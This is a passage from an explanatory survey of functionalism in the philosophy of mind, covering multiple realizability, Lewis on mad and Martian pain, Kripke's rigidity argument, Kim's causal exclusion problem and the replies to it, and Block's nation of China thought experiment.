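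The Martian and octopus examples have different strengths. An identity theorist can say that the silicon Martian would not be in pain, however much it behaved as if it were, and it is hard to settle a disagreement about a creature nobody has met. It is harder to defend the claim that an octopus feels no pain, but we have to find out whether its brain differs from ours in the relevant way.

Block and Fodor also pointed to variation within our own species. Right-handed people usually process language in the left hemisphere, but after an early injury the right hemisphere can take over. Distantly related species that faced similar problems often have similar bodies, and Block and Fodor suggested that they might have similar minds for the same reason, without having similar physiology.

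An identity theorist could say that pain is the state of being in *either* the human brain state, or the octopus one, or any of the others on the list. Putnam thought this too contrived to take seriously, and Block and Fodor added that there is no reason to expect scientific laws about such a mixed set of states. Lewis instead identified pain with different states in different kinds of creature. This is less contrived, but it raises the question of what those states have in common.

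### Are there real cases?

Polger and Shapiro (2023) write in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* that by the mid-1970s the identity theory had "about as many supporters as the flat-Earth hypothesis". They think philosophers abandoned the theory too quickly, and that the supposed cases of multiple realization are weaker than they look.

One problem, which William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale raised in 1999, is that philosophers may have compared minds and brains at different levels of detail. "Pain" is a very coarse description that covers both a stubbed toe and a migraine. If we describe brains just as coarsely, human and octopus brains may turn out to have as much in common as human and octopus pains. If we use enough detail to find differences between the brains, we will probably also find that an octopus's pain has different causes and effects from ours. Neuroscientists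 do often use coarse categories, such as "neuron", which covers cells in very different animals despite many differences in detail.

Given this reply, Putnam can't reach his conclusion just by observing that the brains look different. The levels may still fail to match in some cases. Psychologists might find laws about hunger that apply to both octopuses and people, while neuroscientists find nothing in common between the two at any useful level of description.

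Some of the best-known laboratory evidence that one mental capacity can have different physical bases comes from ferrets. Experimenters redirected the animals' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally deals with hearing, and the ferrets could still see to some extent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sceptics reply that the rewired ferrets saw much worse than ordinary ones and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. If so, the two groups differed in their capacity to see, and the physical bases of that capacity differed less than the rewiring suggests.

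Bermúdez and Cahen, in *Fodor on multiple realizability and nonreductive physicalism*, call the evidence for multiple realization across species "weak at best". By contrast, Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, argues that neuroscientists have themselves proposed a biological concept of multiple realization, as an alternative to assigning one function to each structure.

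Polger and Shapiro suspect that many people accept multiple realizability because they think of the mind as a program, and the same program can run on different computers. They object that a process can resemble a computation without being one. We could describe digestion as a function with undigested food as input and digested food as output, but this is a poor reason to call the stomach a computer. And even if brains compute, a description that leaves out a brain's materials doesn't show that other materials could do the same job.

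They also point to an ambiguity in Putnam's theory. If a thing realizes a machine table whenever we can find *some* way of matching its physical states to the states in the table, then far too many things count as realizing it. Putnam later concluded that every physical system realizes every finite automaton, which was one of his reasons for abandoning the theory. We can avoid this result by requiring the physical states to cause one another in the way the table describes. But then whether a material can realize the table depends on its properties.

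Cao (2022) develops this last point in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*. Philosophers' favourite examples of functional things have one simple job, which many materials can do, but cells in the brain do many jobs at once. Suppose we replace someone's neurons one by one with electronic chips that each give the same outputs for the same inputs as the neuron they replace. The chips would have to handle more than electrical signals, because neurons also respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads to nearby cells without following the connections between them. Astrocytes, which are not neurons, help to regulate the junctions between neurons. Changes in blood flow can affect neural activity, and some molecules that cells use for energy also serve as signals. To leave the rest of the brain working as before, a chip would have to produce and respond to all of this at the right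 speed, and the more of it the chip did, the more like a neuron it would have to be.

How far this counts against multiple realizability depends on what we include in the role of a mental state. Lewis's platitudes about pain don't refer to nitric oxide, so a much cruder system might satisfy them. Cao's argument is stronger against someone who expects to copy a person's entire mental organization in another material. Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about copying very specific capacities under restricted conditions.

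Cao nevertheless remains a functionalist. Even if only something very like a brain could play the roles of our mental states, those states could still be mental because of what they do. Armstrong and Lewis didn't need multiple realizability either, since they argued from the role of pain that pain is a brain state. Doubts about multiple realizability mainly threaten Putnam's reason for rejecting the identity theory.

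To find a real case of one mental state with different physical bases, we would need two kinds of evidence. First, the two creatures would have to be in the same type of mental state by some reasonably detailed standard. Memory, for example, depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Both species learn, but we would also want to know things such as whether they forget in similar ways and whether new learning interferes with old memories in both. Second, the mechanisms would have to do the job differently. If cells in both structures stored memories by the same sort of change in their connections, the different anatomy would matter no more than the colour of a drinks machine. But if the patterns of learning and forgetting matched closely and the storage worked in quite different ways, this would be the kind of case Putnam needs.

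Putnam would need only one such case, because he was attacking the claim that *every* type of mental state is a type of brain state. His view that such a case was "overwhelmingly probable" still seems too confident. But no evidence from animals on Earth would rule out the Martian, so identity theorists would also have to explain why pain could not have a different physical basis elsewhere.

### Why mental states are not machine states

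Even if creatures with very different bodies can share a mental state, that state need not be one of those in a machine table, and Block and Fodor gave several reasons to think it isn't.

A machine is in only one of its table states at a time, but a person can be thirsty, have a headache and expect rain all at once, and what she does may depend on all three together. A single table describing her would therefore need *total* states, each covering her whole condition. For a simple creature that can be thirsty or not, in pain or not, and expecting rain or not, the table needs at least eight states. Thirst is a feature that four of those eight share, rather than a state in the table. Block and Fodor suggested using several automata that run side by side and communicate, which would allow more than one state at a time but would not solve the other problems they raised.

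Machine tables also distinguish mental states too finely. Two states in a table are the same only if they lead to the same outputs and the same next states, with the same probabilities. So if one person is most likely to say "damn" on stubbing a toe and another is most likely to say "darn", they have different types of pain. Any state that leads to the pain must then also differ between the two people, because it leads to a different next state, and so must any state that leads to that one. If every state can eventually lead to every other, two people who differ in a single state have no states in common.

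Beliefs raise a further difficulty. A machine table is a finite list, but apart from limits of memory and lifespan, there seems to be no end to the things a person could believe, such as that one and one make two, that two and two make four, and so on. The belief that it is raining is also, in some sense, part of the belief that it is raining and cold, but nothing in a table makes one state part of another. Sentences also share parts, and there are infinitely many of them. We explain both facts by saying that people build sentences from a stock of words by following rules. Block and Fodor thought that at least some mental states must be built up in a similar way.

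They did not conclude that the mind isn't a computer. A machine that has just gone through 372 steps of a calculation is in what they called a computational state, though this isn't one of the states in its table. Mental states might correspond to computational states of this broader kind. (Block and Fodor also raised the possibility that two people in the same functional state might feel different things, or that one of them might feel nothing, which would be a problem for functionalism generally and not just for machine tables.)

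Block and Fodor recommended classifying mental states the way other scientists classify things. Physicists sort particles by charge and not by distance from the North Pole, because charge appears in the fundamental laws of physics and distance from the North Pole doesn't. If classification works this way, we should look to the laws of psychology to find out which mental states are of the same type.

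### Psychofunctionalism

Psychofunctionalism is the view that scientific psychology gives the roles of mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an example from Fodor's book *Psychological Explanation* (1968). A psychologist who wants to explain why people forget may suppose that experiences leave traces in memory and that these traces decay. She doesn't yet know what a trace is physically, so she describes its decay as the process that makes people forget and that stress or emotion affects in certain ways. Whatever brain process fits this description is the decay of a memory trace, just as anything that pumps blood around a living body is a heart. The chemistry of the process matters only because it enables the process to play this role.

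By contrast, the scientific behaviourism of Watson and Skinner admitted no such inner processes. Critics argued that behaviourists had been relying on mental states without mentioning them. For example, experimenters kept their rats below normal weight and so could assume that the rats were hungry and wanted the food.

Psychofunctionalists can still use Lewis's method of definition, replacing the platitudes with psychologists' findings. Several states can jointly produce effects, so psychofunctionalists don't have to describe a person's whole condition as a single state.

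A scientific theory might distinguish depression from ordinary sadness better than common sense does. If psychologists find no evidence for a state that people commonly talk about, such as buyer's regret, the theory will leave it out. The more detail the theory contains, the fewer creatures it will fit. An octopus whose pain works roughly like ours but differs in ways that only an experimenter would notice might not count as being in pain. This is awkward for people who rejected the identity theory because it seemed to exclude octopuses, though some psychofunctionalists accept the result. And if scientific psychology moves far enough from common sense, it may no longer be about what people mean by "belief" and "pain".

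### Two ways of combining the rival theories

In his 1981 article, Fodor presented functionalism as combining what was right in logical behaviourism with what was right in the identity theory. (He described both, somewhat inaccurately, as new theories of the early 1960s, long after Hempel and Ryle.) Identity theorists were right that mental states are causes, and that one mental state can cause another. Behaviourists could say that Smith drank because he was thirsty, meaning that he was disposed to drink if there was water, and there was water. But they had no account of how one thought leads to the next. In Fodor's view, behaviourists were right that mental states are *relational*. Whether a state is a headache depends on how it is connected with other things, not on what it consists of.

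Functionalists can accept both points. A headache is a state that is caused by things like tension and eye strain, makes people want to be rid of it, and disposes them to take aspirin if they believe aspirin helps. Each particular headache may also be an event in someone's brain, and Fodor thought most functionalists expected this. He rejected only the claim that headaches *as a type* are a type of brain event.

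Fodor recognized that this sort of explanation can be empty. If someone asks what opens the valves in an engine, it doesn't help to say "a valve-opener". He therefore wanted psychologists to posit an inner process only if some mechanism could carry it out. One way to show that a mechanism could is to write a program for the process that a Turing machine could run. So Fodor still used Turing machines to test whether an explanation is mechanical, even though he and Block had given up the idea that a mental state is a state in a machine table.

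Armstrong had offered a similar reconciliation more than a decade earlier, but he and Fodor took different things from behaviourism. For Armstrong, it is part of the concept of pain that pain makes people wince and groan. Fodor kept the idea that mental states are relational but not the claim about what mental words mean. He expected psychologists and physiologists to keep learning more about the causal role of headaches, and his theory doesn't guarantee that the role they find will be the one ordinary speakers have in mind. Armstrong can therefore explain why someone who sees no connection between pain and wincing seems not to understand the word "pain", but Fodor can't.

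Fodor also took less from the identity theory than Armstrong did. Armstrong identified types of mental state with types of brain state, while Fodor identified only particular headaches with particular brain events. Fodor can therefore say without difficulty that Henry and a silicon Martian both have headaches. Armstrong agreed that different physical states might play the causal role in different creatures, but if Henry's type of headache is a type of neural state, it is less clear what Henry and the Martian have in common.

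## Is a mental state the role or its occupant?

Whether Henry and a Martian have anything in common when both are in pain depends on which of two things the word "pain" names. For simplicity, philosophers usually pretend that one kind of neural activity, the firing of C-fibres, plays the whole pain role in human beings. Damage to Henry's body makes his C-fibres fire, and the firing makes him wince and want relief. "Pain" could name this firing, or it could name the more abstract condition of being in *some state or other* that plays the pain role. Both are present in Henry, but a Martian with no C-fibres can share only the second.

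Occupant functionalists, such as Armstrong and Lewis, say that Henry's pain is the firing of his C-fibres. Role functionalists, such as Putnam, say that it is the more abstract condition of being in some state that plays the pain role. The claim that mental states are real neurophysiological states is therefore literally true only on the occupant view. A role functionalist can agree that every particular human pain is a brain event and that nothing non-physical is involved, but she denies that pain is a type of neural state, just as being a sleeping pill is not a type of chemical.

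### Pain and being in pain

One brand of sleeping pill may contain an antihistamine and another a barbiturate. "The active ingredient" then refers to a different drug in each brand, although both brands have the property of containing something that makes people sleep. Lewis thought that "pain" works like "the active ingredient". In *Reduction of Mind*, he distinguished pain, which may be a different state in different kinds of creature, from *being in pain*, a single property that all creatures in pain share. A creature has this property if it is in whatever state occupies the pain role for its kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he had already drawn the distinction in a 1966 footnote, where he called the shared property "the attribute of having pain".

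So Lewis could say that Henry and the Martian are both in pain, in the same sense. He denied only that "pain" names what they share, because pain is by definition a state that makes people wince, and he thought the shared property never makes anyone do anything. He compared this to meat that cooks because someone fries it in Footscray. The meat also has the property of being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora, but it would be absurd to count this property as a further cause of the cooking. Being in pain is an even more mixed property, since it covers C-fibre firing in people, something else in Martians, and so on for every possible kind of creature.

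Lewis concluded that role functionalists have the right properties in mind but give them the wrong names. He regretted that some philosophers use this question to decide who counts as a functionalist, and wrote, "I do not know whether I am a 'functionalist'".

The two sides agree about what goes on inside Henry and the Martian, but their dispute is about more than words, because each view raises a different problem. On the occupant view, human pain is neural, but the Martian's pain is a different state from Henry's, so a psychologist who studied pain in both species would be studying two states under one name. Many functionalists find this hard to accept, because they were attracted to the theory by the idea that creatures with the same organization have the same mental states. On the role view, Henry and the Martian share a state, but it isn't a neural one, and it is unclear whether it can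 cause anything.

The occupant view seems to imply that even two humans, Henry and his dentist, have different pains if slightly different neural states play the pain role in them. Lewis warned against finding such differences too quickly. He imagined two calculators that add columns of figures in the same way, except that a switch makes one store the number it is carrying in register A and the other in register B. We could say that different states play the role of carrying seventeen in the two machines, but Lewis preferred to say that in both machines a state of *the register that the switch selects* plays it. This is sensible for calculators, but each such redescription makes the occupant a little more abstract. If we continued until one description fitted both Henry and the Martian, we would have something very like the role view.

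Lewis also saw no need to follow Fodor in identifying only particular pains with particular brain events. Part of pain's role is to stop people from giving their full attention to anything else. When a pain does this, that full attention never occurs, so there is no particular event for that pain to be related to. Lewis therefore thought that causal roles belong to types of state. Human pain could still be one type of neural state, even if Martian pain was something else.

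### Mad pain and Martian pain

In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis described two characters who pose problems for simple versions of both theories. The Martian reacts to injury much as we do, but his mind is hydraulic. When someone pinches his skin, small cavities in his feet inflate, and this makes him groan and try to stop the pinching. The madman is a human whose pain has unusual causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it. The pain turns his thoughts to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it.

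Lewis thought that both the madman and the Martian could be in pain. An identity theorist who says that pain is the firing of C-fibres has to deny that the Martian can be in pain, and a functionalist who says that a creature is in pain only if one of its states plays the pain role *in that creature* has to deny that the madman can be.

*Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* (Alward 2004) sets out and criticizes Lewis's solution, which has two parts. First, a state is pain *for a population* if, with few exceptions, it has the causes and effects of the pain role whenever a member of that population is in it. Second, an individual is in pain if he is in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. The firing of C-fibres is pain for human beings, so the madman is in pain when his C-fibres fire, even though the firing makes him snap his fingers. The inflation of foot cavities is pain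 for Martians, so the Martian is in pain when his cavities inflate. This also explains what Lewis meant in 1966 by the "typical" causes and effects of an experience. They are typical of a population but need not occur in every member, such as a lifelong paralytic.

Lewis then had to say which population is the appropriate one, and he gave four conditions that count in a population's favour:

1. It is the human population.
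2. The creature belongs to it.
3. The creature is not exceptional in it.
4. It is a natural kind, such as a species.

The hard case is a mad Martian, whose foot cavities inflate for the wrong reasons and with the wrong results. Lewis was inclined to say that this creature is in pain when its cavities inflate. He thought his theory agreed, as long as conditions 2 and 4 together outweigh either of the others alone. Alward objects that Lewis has counted wrongly, because each of the rival populations also meets two conditions:

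| Population | 1. Human | 2. Includes the mad Martian | 3. He is unexceptional in it | 4. Natural kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human beings | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Martians | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mad Martians | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If the four conditions count equally, nothing favours the Martians. Alward considers giving conditions 1 and 3 less weight than the others, but finds that each would then have to outweigh the other in some cases. Suppose the madman belongs to a wider genus of animals in which C-fibres normally do what they do in him. We can class him with human beings rather than with the genus only if condition 1 outweighs condition 3. But we should class a thinking robot with other robots of its design rather than with human beings, even though those robots are not a natural kind. Alward argues that this requires condition 3 to outweigh condition 1.

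This conflict seems avoidable. Alward gives conditions 2 and 4 the same weight, but it would be natural to make condition 2 a requirement, so that we compare creatures only with populations they belong to. Human beings would then no longer be a candidate population for the robot, and condition 1 could outweigh condition 3 without harm. A *mad* robot would still be a problem. Robots of its design don't form a natural kind, so Lewis's conditions would favour the smaller population of robots that share its fault.

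Lewis gave up trying to account for pain in a creature that is mad, alien and the only one of its kind. He was willing to deny that it could be in pain, because he had no firm opinion about so strange a case.

His solution also makes one person's pain depend on what other people are like. Elliott's *Of Mice and Madmen* discusses a version of this complaint that Joseph Owens published in 1986. Suppose we place Mary in two different communities without changing her body. In the first, the state she is in plays the pain role for nearly everyone, while in the second a different state does. She then seems to be in pain only in the first. Killing enough of the right people might therefore relieve someone's pain, an odd result that the title of *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) conveys.

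Elliott answers that the population needn't be Mary's neighbours. Lewis included all past, present and future human beings, and human beings as they would be in similar possible situations, so changing a few communities would make no difference. But such a large population creates a new problem, which Elliott explains with six mice. Each mouse has five neurons, of type *a* or type *b*, and no two mice have the same mixture. The three with mostly *a* neurons behave in one way and the three with mostly *b* neurons in another, so we naturally suppose that each group is in a different mental state. But if "few exceptions" allows one exception in each group, we can swap one mouse from each group and count each as an exception in its new group. The new groups fit Lewis's definition as well as the old ones. We can do this with any of the mice, so there is no fact about which mental state any of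 them is in.

Among billions of people, swapping two would make even less difference to what is typical, so the definition wouldn't settle whether Henry is in pain. Elliott doesn't think this is a reason to abandon Lewis's functionalism. One possible repair is to prefer occupants that are natural states. "Having mostly *a* neurons" marks a real similarity between mice, whereas "having mostly *a* neurons, unless one is this particular mouse" doesn't. Elliott thinks this repair has its own difficulties, but it seems to be the right kind of answer. Lewis had already used naturalness to limit what a person's beliefs and desires could be about.

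### Kripke on the name "pain"

On Lewis's view, human pain could have been a different state. If other nerve fibres had evolved to play the pain role, "pain" would have applied to their firing. Saul Kripke's work of the early 1970s seems to rule this out.

Kripke called a term a *rigid designator* if it names the same thing in every possible situation. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" isn't, because someone else might have invented them. If two rigid terms name one thing, they could not have named two, so the identity is necessary even when people have to discover it. Early identity theorists thought that lightning is an electrical discharge but might not have been, and they thought the same about sensations and brain processes. As *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015) explains, Kripke argued that they were wrong about both. His argument about pain runs roughly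 as follows:

1. "Pain" and "the firing of C-fibres" are both rigid.
2. So if pain is the firing of C-fibres, neither could occur without the other.
3. It seems that either could occur without the other.
4. We can explain away a similar appearance about heat. We seem to imagine heat without moving molecules, but we really imagine something else that gives people the sensation of heat.
5. We can't explain away the appearance about pain like this, because whatever feels like pain is pain.
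6. So pain is not the firing of C-fibres.

Lewis rejected the first step. He thought "pain" works like "the inventor of bifocals", so he could agree that pain might have occurred without C-fibres. He remarked that Kripke "vigorously intuits" that "pain" is rigid, and said he had no such intuition.

Lewis also argued that "pain" is not a rigid name for the state that occupies the pain role. Suppose you were in severe and unmistakable pain, and state C occupied the pain role in you. Now imagine a situation as much like that one as possible, except that a different state, D, occupied the role and you were in D instead. Lewis thought you could not tell the two situations apart without laborious investigation. But if "pain" rigidly named C, you would not be in pain in the second situation, and it should be very easy to tell severe pain from no pain. Lewis admitted that someone who believes C is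 non-physical could say that the two situations would feel different.

This argument works well against anyone who says that "pain" rigidly names a neural state. It is less effective against role functionalists, who can say that you were in pain in both situations because "pain" names what the situations have in common. On their view the word is rigid because it names the same abstract condition in every possible situation. Lewis replied that they would have to deny that "pain" names the state that actually occupies the role, and he wrote, "I call that denial a reductio". But role functionalists have denied this from the start, so he had little reason to expect them to find the denial absurd.

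*Metaphysics of Pain; Semantics of 'Pain'* proposes to settle the dispute between Kripke and Lewis by asking whose use of "pain" better fits the conviction that a state is pain if and only if it feels like pain. Lewis agreed in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) that pain is a feeling and insisted that he was describing that feeling, so he did not reject the conviction. If C and D feel the same, the conviction fits the role view as well as Lewis's. Schwarz, in *Non-rigid atomic expressions*, favours the role view partly because "pain" would otherwise be a rather unusual word. We expect a description like "the inventor of bifocals" to pick out different people in different possible situations, but it is more surprising when a simple word varies in this way.

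*Lewisian Semantics for Restricted Type-Identities* points out that if there are Martians in the actual world, the pain role has more than one actual occupant, so we can't make Lewis's "pain" rigid by stipulating that it always names the state that *actually* occupies the role. We could fix the meaning of "pain in humans" this way, but pain in humans is not the same thing as pain.

### What is left for the role to do?

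Functionalists claimed an advantage over behaviourists because they could say that pain makes people wince. An occupant functionalist is clearly entitled to say this, since the firing of C-fibres can cause a wince if anything can, but it is less clear that a role functionalist is.

*Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, by Yablo, introduces the problem with a scene from Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine*. Twelve-year-old Douglas stands in a cupola at dawn and orders the town to wake up. Windows light up, the courthouse clock strikes, and the sun rises when he points to the east. We wouldn't think that Douglas made the clock strike, because its cogwheels and clapper already guaranteed that it would. But the movement of his finger also has physical causes that guarantee it. If those causes leave no causal role for anything else, his decision to point didn't move his finger, just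 as his command didn't make the clock strike.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, developing an argument by Norman Malcolm, turned this reasoning against role functionalists. In the case of Henry's wince, it has five premises:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Henry's wince is a physical event, and the firing of his C-fibres is sufficient for it.
3. Being in pain, as role functionalists understand it, is not the same as having firing C-fibres.
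4. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it, unless the event has two causes that would each have been enough.
5. Winces do not regularly have two such causes.

It follows that being in pain does not cause Henry to wince.

The first premise closely resembles the working hypothesis about physics in Lewis's argument for materialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) explains that defenders of this premise usually appeal to the record of science, in which physicists have never had to mention anything mental to explain a physical event. The second premise applies the first to Henry. The firing is sufficient only given the rest of his nervous system, but that is physical too. Role functionalists accept the third premise because the Martian is in pain without C-fibres. The fourth allows for cases like a firing squad, in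 which two bullets may each be enough to kill the prisoner. It seems implausible, as *Exclusion problem* says, that this happens whenever a mental state has a physical effect. Two separate causes converging on every wince would be a remarkable coincidence, so most philosophers accept the fifth premise as well.

Role functionalists sometimes reply that each particular pain is a brain event, so it causes whatever that brain event causes. This is true on their view, but a cause can have features that are irrelevant to its effect. If someone throws a brick through a window, the brick's weight helps to break the glass, but its price doesn't. Kim asks whether the brain event makes Henry wince partly *because it is a pain*. If its neural properties alone make him wince, being a pain seems more like the brick's price than its weight.

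The same argument would apply to any property that different physical structures can have, such as being a heart or a storm. Some philosophers infer that the argument must contain a mistake, since hearts certainly pump blood. Others reply that we still need to know *how* such properties can make a difference. Both seem right. We have better reason to believe that hearts and storms have effects than to believe the fourth premise, but that doesn't tell us what is wrong with the premise.

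### Wincing by definition

Role functionalists face a further problem that does not generally arise for hearts or storms. Suppose being in pain is, among other things, being in a state that makes people wince. Then "Henry winced because he was in pain" seems to mean that he winced because he was in a state that makes people wince. This is like saying that a pill put someone to sleep because it was a sleeping pill.

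The objection also has a metaphysical version. Many philosophers follow David Hume in holding that a cause and its effect are distinct things, either of which could have existed without the other. If being in pain guarantees wincing by definition, pain could not exist without wincing, and so on this view it does not cause wincing.

Donald Davidson had answered a similar objection to the view that people's reasons cause their actions. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true but not very informative. We can make it informative by describing the cause differently, for example as the lighting of a match. An occupant functionalist can do the same by replacing "pain" with "the firing of C-fibres". Lewis thought his definitions therefore involved no mysterious bond between cause and effect. The firing of C-fibres might have had quite different effects, but then it would not have deserved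 the name "pain". A role functionalist can't replace "pain" in this way, because on her view being in pain is just being in a state with the right causes and effects.

She can reply that the explanation is uninformative only if we forget the rest of the role. When we learn that Henry winced because he was in pain, we also learn that something has probably damaged his body and that he wants relief. We can rule out that he was imitating a colleague or had something in his eye. But most of what the explanation adds is about the other causes and effects of Henry's state, not about why the state made him wince.

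Louise Antony and Joseph Levine suggested that pain might also have effects that do not follow from its definition. Psychologists might make the informative discovery, for example, that pain makes people resilient or submissive. This suggestion doesn't cover wincing, the most obvious effect, unless we remove it from the definition and define pain only by its effects on other mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a likely form for the best functional theories. But someone who follows Armstrong or Lewis can't easily accept it, because Armstrong and Lewis wanted to keep behaviourism's link in meaning between pain and wincing. Letting pain cause wincing in this way gives up part of the reconciliation.

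### Four ways to give the role some work

One reply to Kim is that his standard for causation is too strict. Barry Loewer and others hold that for one thing to cause another is, roughly, for the second to depend on the first. If Henry had not been in pain, he would not have winced, and perhaps that is enough for his pain to have caused the wince. Henry also differs from the prisoner in front of the firing squad. Each bullet could have arrived without the other, but with Henry's nervous system as it is, his C-fibres could not have fired without his being in pain, so no coincidence is needed. Karen Bennett has defended a reply of this sort.

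The difficulty is to exclude things that accompany a cause without being causes themselves. Henry could have been free of pain only if his C-fibres had not been firing, so the claim that he would not have winced without the pain may be true only because of what the firing does. We can't test this by removing the pain and keeping the firing, as we could disconnect a warning light to see whether the motor still ran. Loewer can reply that an abstract property never needs to have effects independently of the physical facts that make it present, which seems fair. But Kim wanted to know what *produces* the wince, and someone who thinks of causes as producing their effects won't be satisfied to learn that the wince depends on the pain.

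Yablo argues that pain can be a better candidate for the cause than the neural state. He compares pain to a *determinable* property, such as being red, and the neural state to one of its *determinates*, such as being scarlet. *Determining the Mental to Physical Relationship* describes his example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things, who pecks at a scarlet patch. The patch's being scarlet is enough to make her peck, but that doesn't make its being red irrelevant. Being red is the better explanation, because she would have pecked at a crimson patch too. Yablo says a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning it should include enough to bring about the effect but nothing unnecessary. If Henry would still have winced with different neurons playing the pain role, the particular neurons are an unnecessary detail, and his pain is the more proportional cause.

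Harbecke separates two claims in this reply, that determinables and determinates don't compete to be causes and that mental properties are related to physical ones as determinables to determinates. Critics have attacked both, but the second seems more vulnerable. According to *Crimson brain, red mind*, two determinates of the same determinable must exclude each other, as being scarlet all over excludes being crimson all over, but mental and physical properties don't meet this requirement. Nothing obvious prevents an unusual creature from having both C-fibres and foot cavities that play the pain role. Scarlet and crimson also differ in colour, whereas C-fibres and foot cavities needn't differ in anything to do with pain. *Determination and mental causation* reaches a similar conclusion about dispositional theories of mental states, which are close relatives of role functionalism.

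Yablo could give up the comparison with colours and keep the idea of proportionality, but Lewis's example of the meat then raises a problem. Suppose the meat was fried in Footscray but would have cooked just as well if boiled in Bundoora. Being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora then seems more proportional to its cooking than being fried in Footscray, yet it is not a better candidate for the cause. The natural answer is that being *hot enough* is better than either, because it is what frying and boiling have in common. So a role functionalist has to show that being in pain is like being hot enough, and not like an arbitrary list of alternatives. This is difficult because heat has a nature apart from its power to cook meat, whereas being in pain is supposed to have no nature apart from its causes and effects.

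A related proposal is that pain and the firing of C-fibres cause different things. The firing explains the exact movements Henry's fingers make when he rings the dentist, while his pain explains why he makes some movements or other that amount to ringing the dentist. The Martian could ring the dentist with quite different movements. The proposal seems right about what we want each explanation for. But if the firing causes Henry's exact movements, and those movements amount to ringing the dentist, then the firing has already caused everything the pain was supposed to explain.

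The firing of C-fibres has many causal powers, such as the power to make people wince and to affect a nearby electrode. Sydney Shoemaker held that pain has only some of these powers, a proper subset. *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* explains that he understood the relation between red and scarlet in the same way. On this view, pain needn't compete with the neural state as a cause, because a part needn't compete with its whole. If Gus steps on Lilian's toe, both Gus and his foot cause her discomfort, and nobody thinks she has been hurt twice.

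This explains better than Yablo's comparison why pain and its occupant are not rivals, but it takes for granted that pain has powers of its own to form a subset. Kim could say that the firing has the power to make Henry wince, and that calling some of its powers "pain" adds no further effects. On Shoemaker's view, properties in general consist of causal powers, so he could reply that pain needs nothing more to be a real property with real effects. He also rejected Hume's view that a cause and its effect could always occur without each other, which removes one objection to effects that follow from a definition. But both of these are large claims about properties of every kind, and the claim that causal connections are necessary remains a minority view.

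Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit conceded more, distinguishing properties that produce an effect from properties that are only relevant to explaining it. In their example, a sealed glass flask cracks when the water in it boils. One molecule strikes the glass and breaks a bond, but we explain the crack by the temperature of the water, which made it almost certain that some molecule would do so. Jackson and Pettit called this a *program explanation*, because the temperature ensures that some molecule will break the glass, as a computer program ensures that some electrical events will happen without itself producing them. Similarly, Henry's being in pain ensures that he is in some neural state that will make him wince.

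Jackson and Pettit's account is the most natural fit for role functionalism, since on that view being in pain is being in some state or other that plays the pain role. It also explains why we can learn something by hearing that Henry winced from pain even if we know nothing about his neurons. But it gives up the claim that pain, as a type of state, produces winces, and many people would call that a form of epiphenomenalism.

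### Back to Ryle?

If role functionalists concede this, their view of pain begins to resemble Ryle's view of brittleness, because the property they cite to explain the wince does not produce it.

Role functionalism only partly resembles Ryle's view. The dispositions Ryle described implied nothing about Henry's inner states, but on the role view Henry can't be in pain unless some inner state is actually playing the role. In human beings this is presumably a neural state that causes the groan. So a role functionalist can explain two things that Ryle couldn't explain satisfactorily. A toothache can wake Henry at three in the morning because his being in pain then consists partly in his being in a state that can wake him, and one thought can lead to another while he sits still because the occupant of one role causes the occupant of the next.

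She has more trouble with the claim that Henry woke up because of what makes his state a *pain*. Loewer's dependence gives her a reasonable sense in which this is true, and people who think hearts and storms are causes have little reason to ask for more. But if the objection to behaviourism was that Ryle's dispositions do not themselves produce effects, the same objection applies to the roles. Armstrong and Lewis avoided it by identifying human pain with the neural state that occupies the role. They could therefore claim without qualification that pain makes Henry wince, but they had to accept that the Martian's pain is a different state.

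## Can something have the right organization and no mind?

Armstrong and Lewis disagree with role functionalists about what the word "pain" names, but both sides think that a creature whose states play the right causal roles can be in pain, whatever it is made of. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block argued that this view attributes minds to things that lack them.

Block begins with a deliberately simple theory. Skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and makes people say "ouch", and worry makes them wrinkle their brows. If Lewis's method is used to turn this theory into a definition of pain, anyone could build a machine that satisfies it from artificial skin, a movable brow, a tape recording of "ouch" and two internal states with the right connections. The machine would feel nothing. A functionalist will answer that the real role of pain is far richer, so this machine doesn't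 show that one with the full role would also feel nothing. Block's best-known example is meant to meet this reply by describing a system that has the full role.

### The nation of China

Imagine a body that looks like yours from the outside but has a hollow head. Nerves from its sense organs run to a bank of lights inside the head, and buttons there send signals to its muscles. A crowd of little men presses the buttons, following a machine table that describes you. A card on the wall shows which state the system is in. One man's only job is to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card shows G and light 17 comes on. Each of the others handles a different combination of state and input, and none of these jobs takes much intelligence.

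In Block's next, slightly less fanciful version of the story, the government of China agrees to take part, and each of a billion citizens does the job of one little man for an hour. Two-way radios link the citizens to one another and to the artificial body, and satellites display the current state where everyone can see it.

In many retellings, each citizen imitates one of your neurons. In Block's version, each carries out one entry in the table, so the system need not work like your brain. He considered the neuron version in a footnote and thought that intuition fails there.

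If the table describes you well enough, the system shares your functional organization. Block argues that an hour is long enough for this, because a system's organization at a given time includes what it *would* do in other states and with other inputs. Your organization, for example, determines how you would react to a week of reading nothing but *Reader's Digest*. It can be true of the Chinese system during its hour that it would react the same way, even if everyone then goes home.

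Suppose someone pinches the artificial body. Messages go back and forth across China, the letter on the satellites changes, and the body winces. None of the citizens is in pain, and it is hard to believe that the whole system is. Block claims only that there is "prima facie doubt" about whether the system has any mental states, and especially about whether it feels anything.

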